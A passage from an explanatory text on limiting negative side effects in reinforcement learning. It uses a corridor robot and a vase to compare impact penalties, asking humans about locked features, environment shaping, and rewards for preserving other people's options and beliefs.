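A designer can therefore give the penalty its own encoder, trained without the task's reward. The robot's main encoder then learns from the penalised reward. In the corridor, turning left at Start now gives an immediate reward of $-0.81\lambda$ if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken, so the two versions of Start no longer merge. The coarsest bisimulation grows from four blocks to five, and the robot keeps track of the vase only at Start, where the vase's condition affects its choice.

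Working in this order has drawbacks. In SafeLife, a run with AUP took 8 GPU-hours instead of 6, and the agent spent more than a fifth of its steps on preparation before it began the task. The penalty can protect only what the encoder keeps, and an encoder trained with a reconstruction loss may leave out a small vase. Random exploration also does damage before any penalty exists. A corridor robot that tosses a coin to decide how to move while it gathers images breaks the vase in half of its first runs. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP restrains only the finished policy, and an agent can still make damaging mistakes while it learns.

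### Asking people

Another approach has the agent ask people which features it may change. As Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar summarise it, a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh first treats every uncertain feature as locked. If the agent can do its task without altering a locked feature, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person about a few features, chosen to reduce its worst-case regret the most, and plans again. With the vase as a locked feature, the corridor robot would take the Ramp and would ask someone only if the Ramp were closed. In a 2020 extension, the agent stops work if it can't avoid the side effects.

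A robot that plans on the four blocks has no vase feature to lock. The short route changes nothing on its list of features, so the robot would break the vase without asking. Krakovna and colleagues object that the method therefore moves the burden to whoever writes that list. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that human feedback is expensive and can be late or biased, and that the agent's features may not match anything a person would recognise.

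### Moving the vase

People can also change the surroundings instead of the robot. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, the robot shows a person a few runs of its policy, and the person chooses the change with the highest utility:

$$U = (\text{damage before} - \text{damage after}) - \text{cost of the change}.$$

In a simulated box-pushing task, knocking over a vase reduced utility by 5 and moving the vase reduced it by 1, so moving it had a net utility of 4. After at most five sample runs, the person's side of the algorithm found a change that prevented the damage without changing the robot's route. Giving the robot 500 pieces of feedback on its actions hardly reduced the damage unless it generalised from them to new situations.

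Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proved that changing features the policy doesn't depend on leaves the policy unchanged. The robot's policy doesn't depend on the vase, which is an advantage here because moving the vase won't change the policy.

In a survey of 180 people, 74 per cent said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and about two-thirds of those said they would pay $10 for it. This method covers only mild damage in places that people can rearrange.

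### Other people's options and knowledge

The penalties so far protect the robot's own options, which may differ from those of the vase's owner. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, instead give the robot an extra reward at the end of its task for the prospects it leaves to a person who acts afterwards:

$$\gamma\,\alpha\;\mathbb E_V\big[V(h, s)\big].$$

$V$ is the person's expected return, averaged over their possible goals; $s$ is the final state; and $h$ is what the person has observed. If the owner values an intact vase at 1 and a broken one at 0, the long route gains $0.729\alpha$ at Start, and the robot takes it when $\alpha$ is above about 0.12. The robot could also earn this reward by improving things for the owner. To reward only the avoidance of harm, the designer can cap the reward at the value of the starting state.

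The history $h$ matters because the robot can harm people by making their beliefs false. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards, cooks, and puts the things away. A person then comes for one of them and can't see into closed cupboards. Without the extra reward, the robot put everything into one cupboard because that was quicker. This lowered the person's score by 7 points in one test, and a person who checked only one cupboard never finished. With the extra reward, the robot put each item back where the person expected it, which lowered its own score by 4 points. In another test, it walked around a "Wet Floor" sign that it knocked over without the extra reward. An image of the kitchen shows where the dishes are but not where the person believes they are, so even an encoder that reconstructs every pixel could omit the information needed to detect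 this kind of harm.

The robot in these tests saw the whole kitchen, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand. For real people, they suggest inferring goals from behaviour. A robot could learn this way that its owner cares about the vase, but only from records that include the vase.
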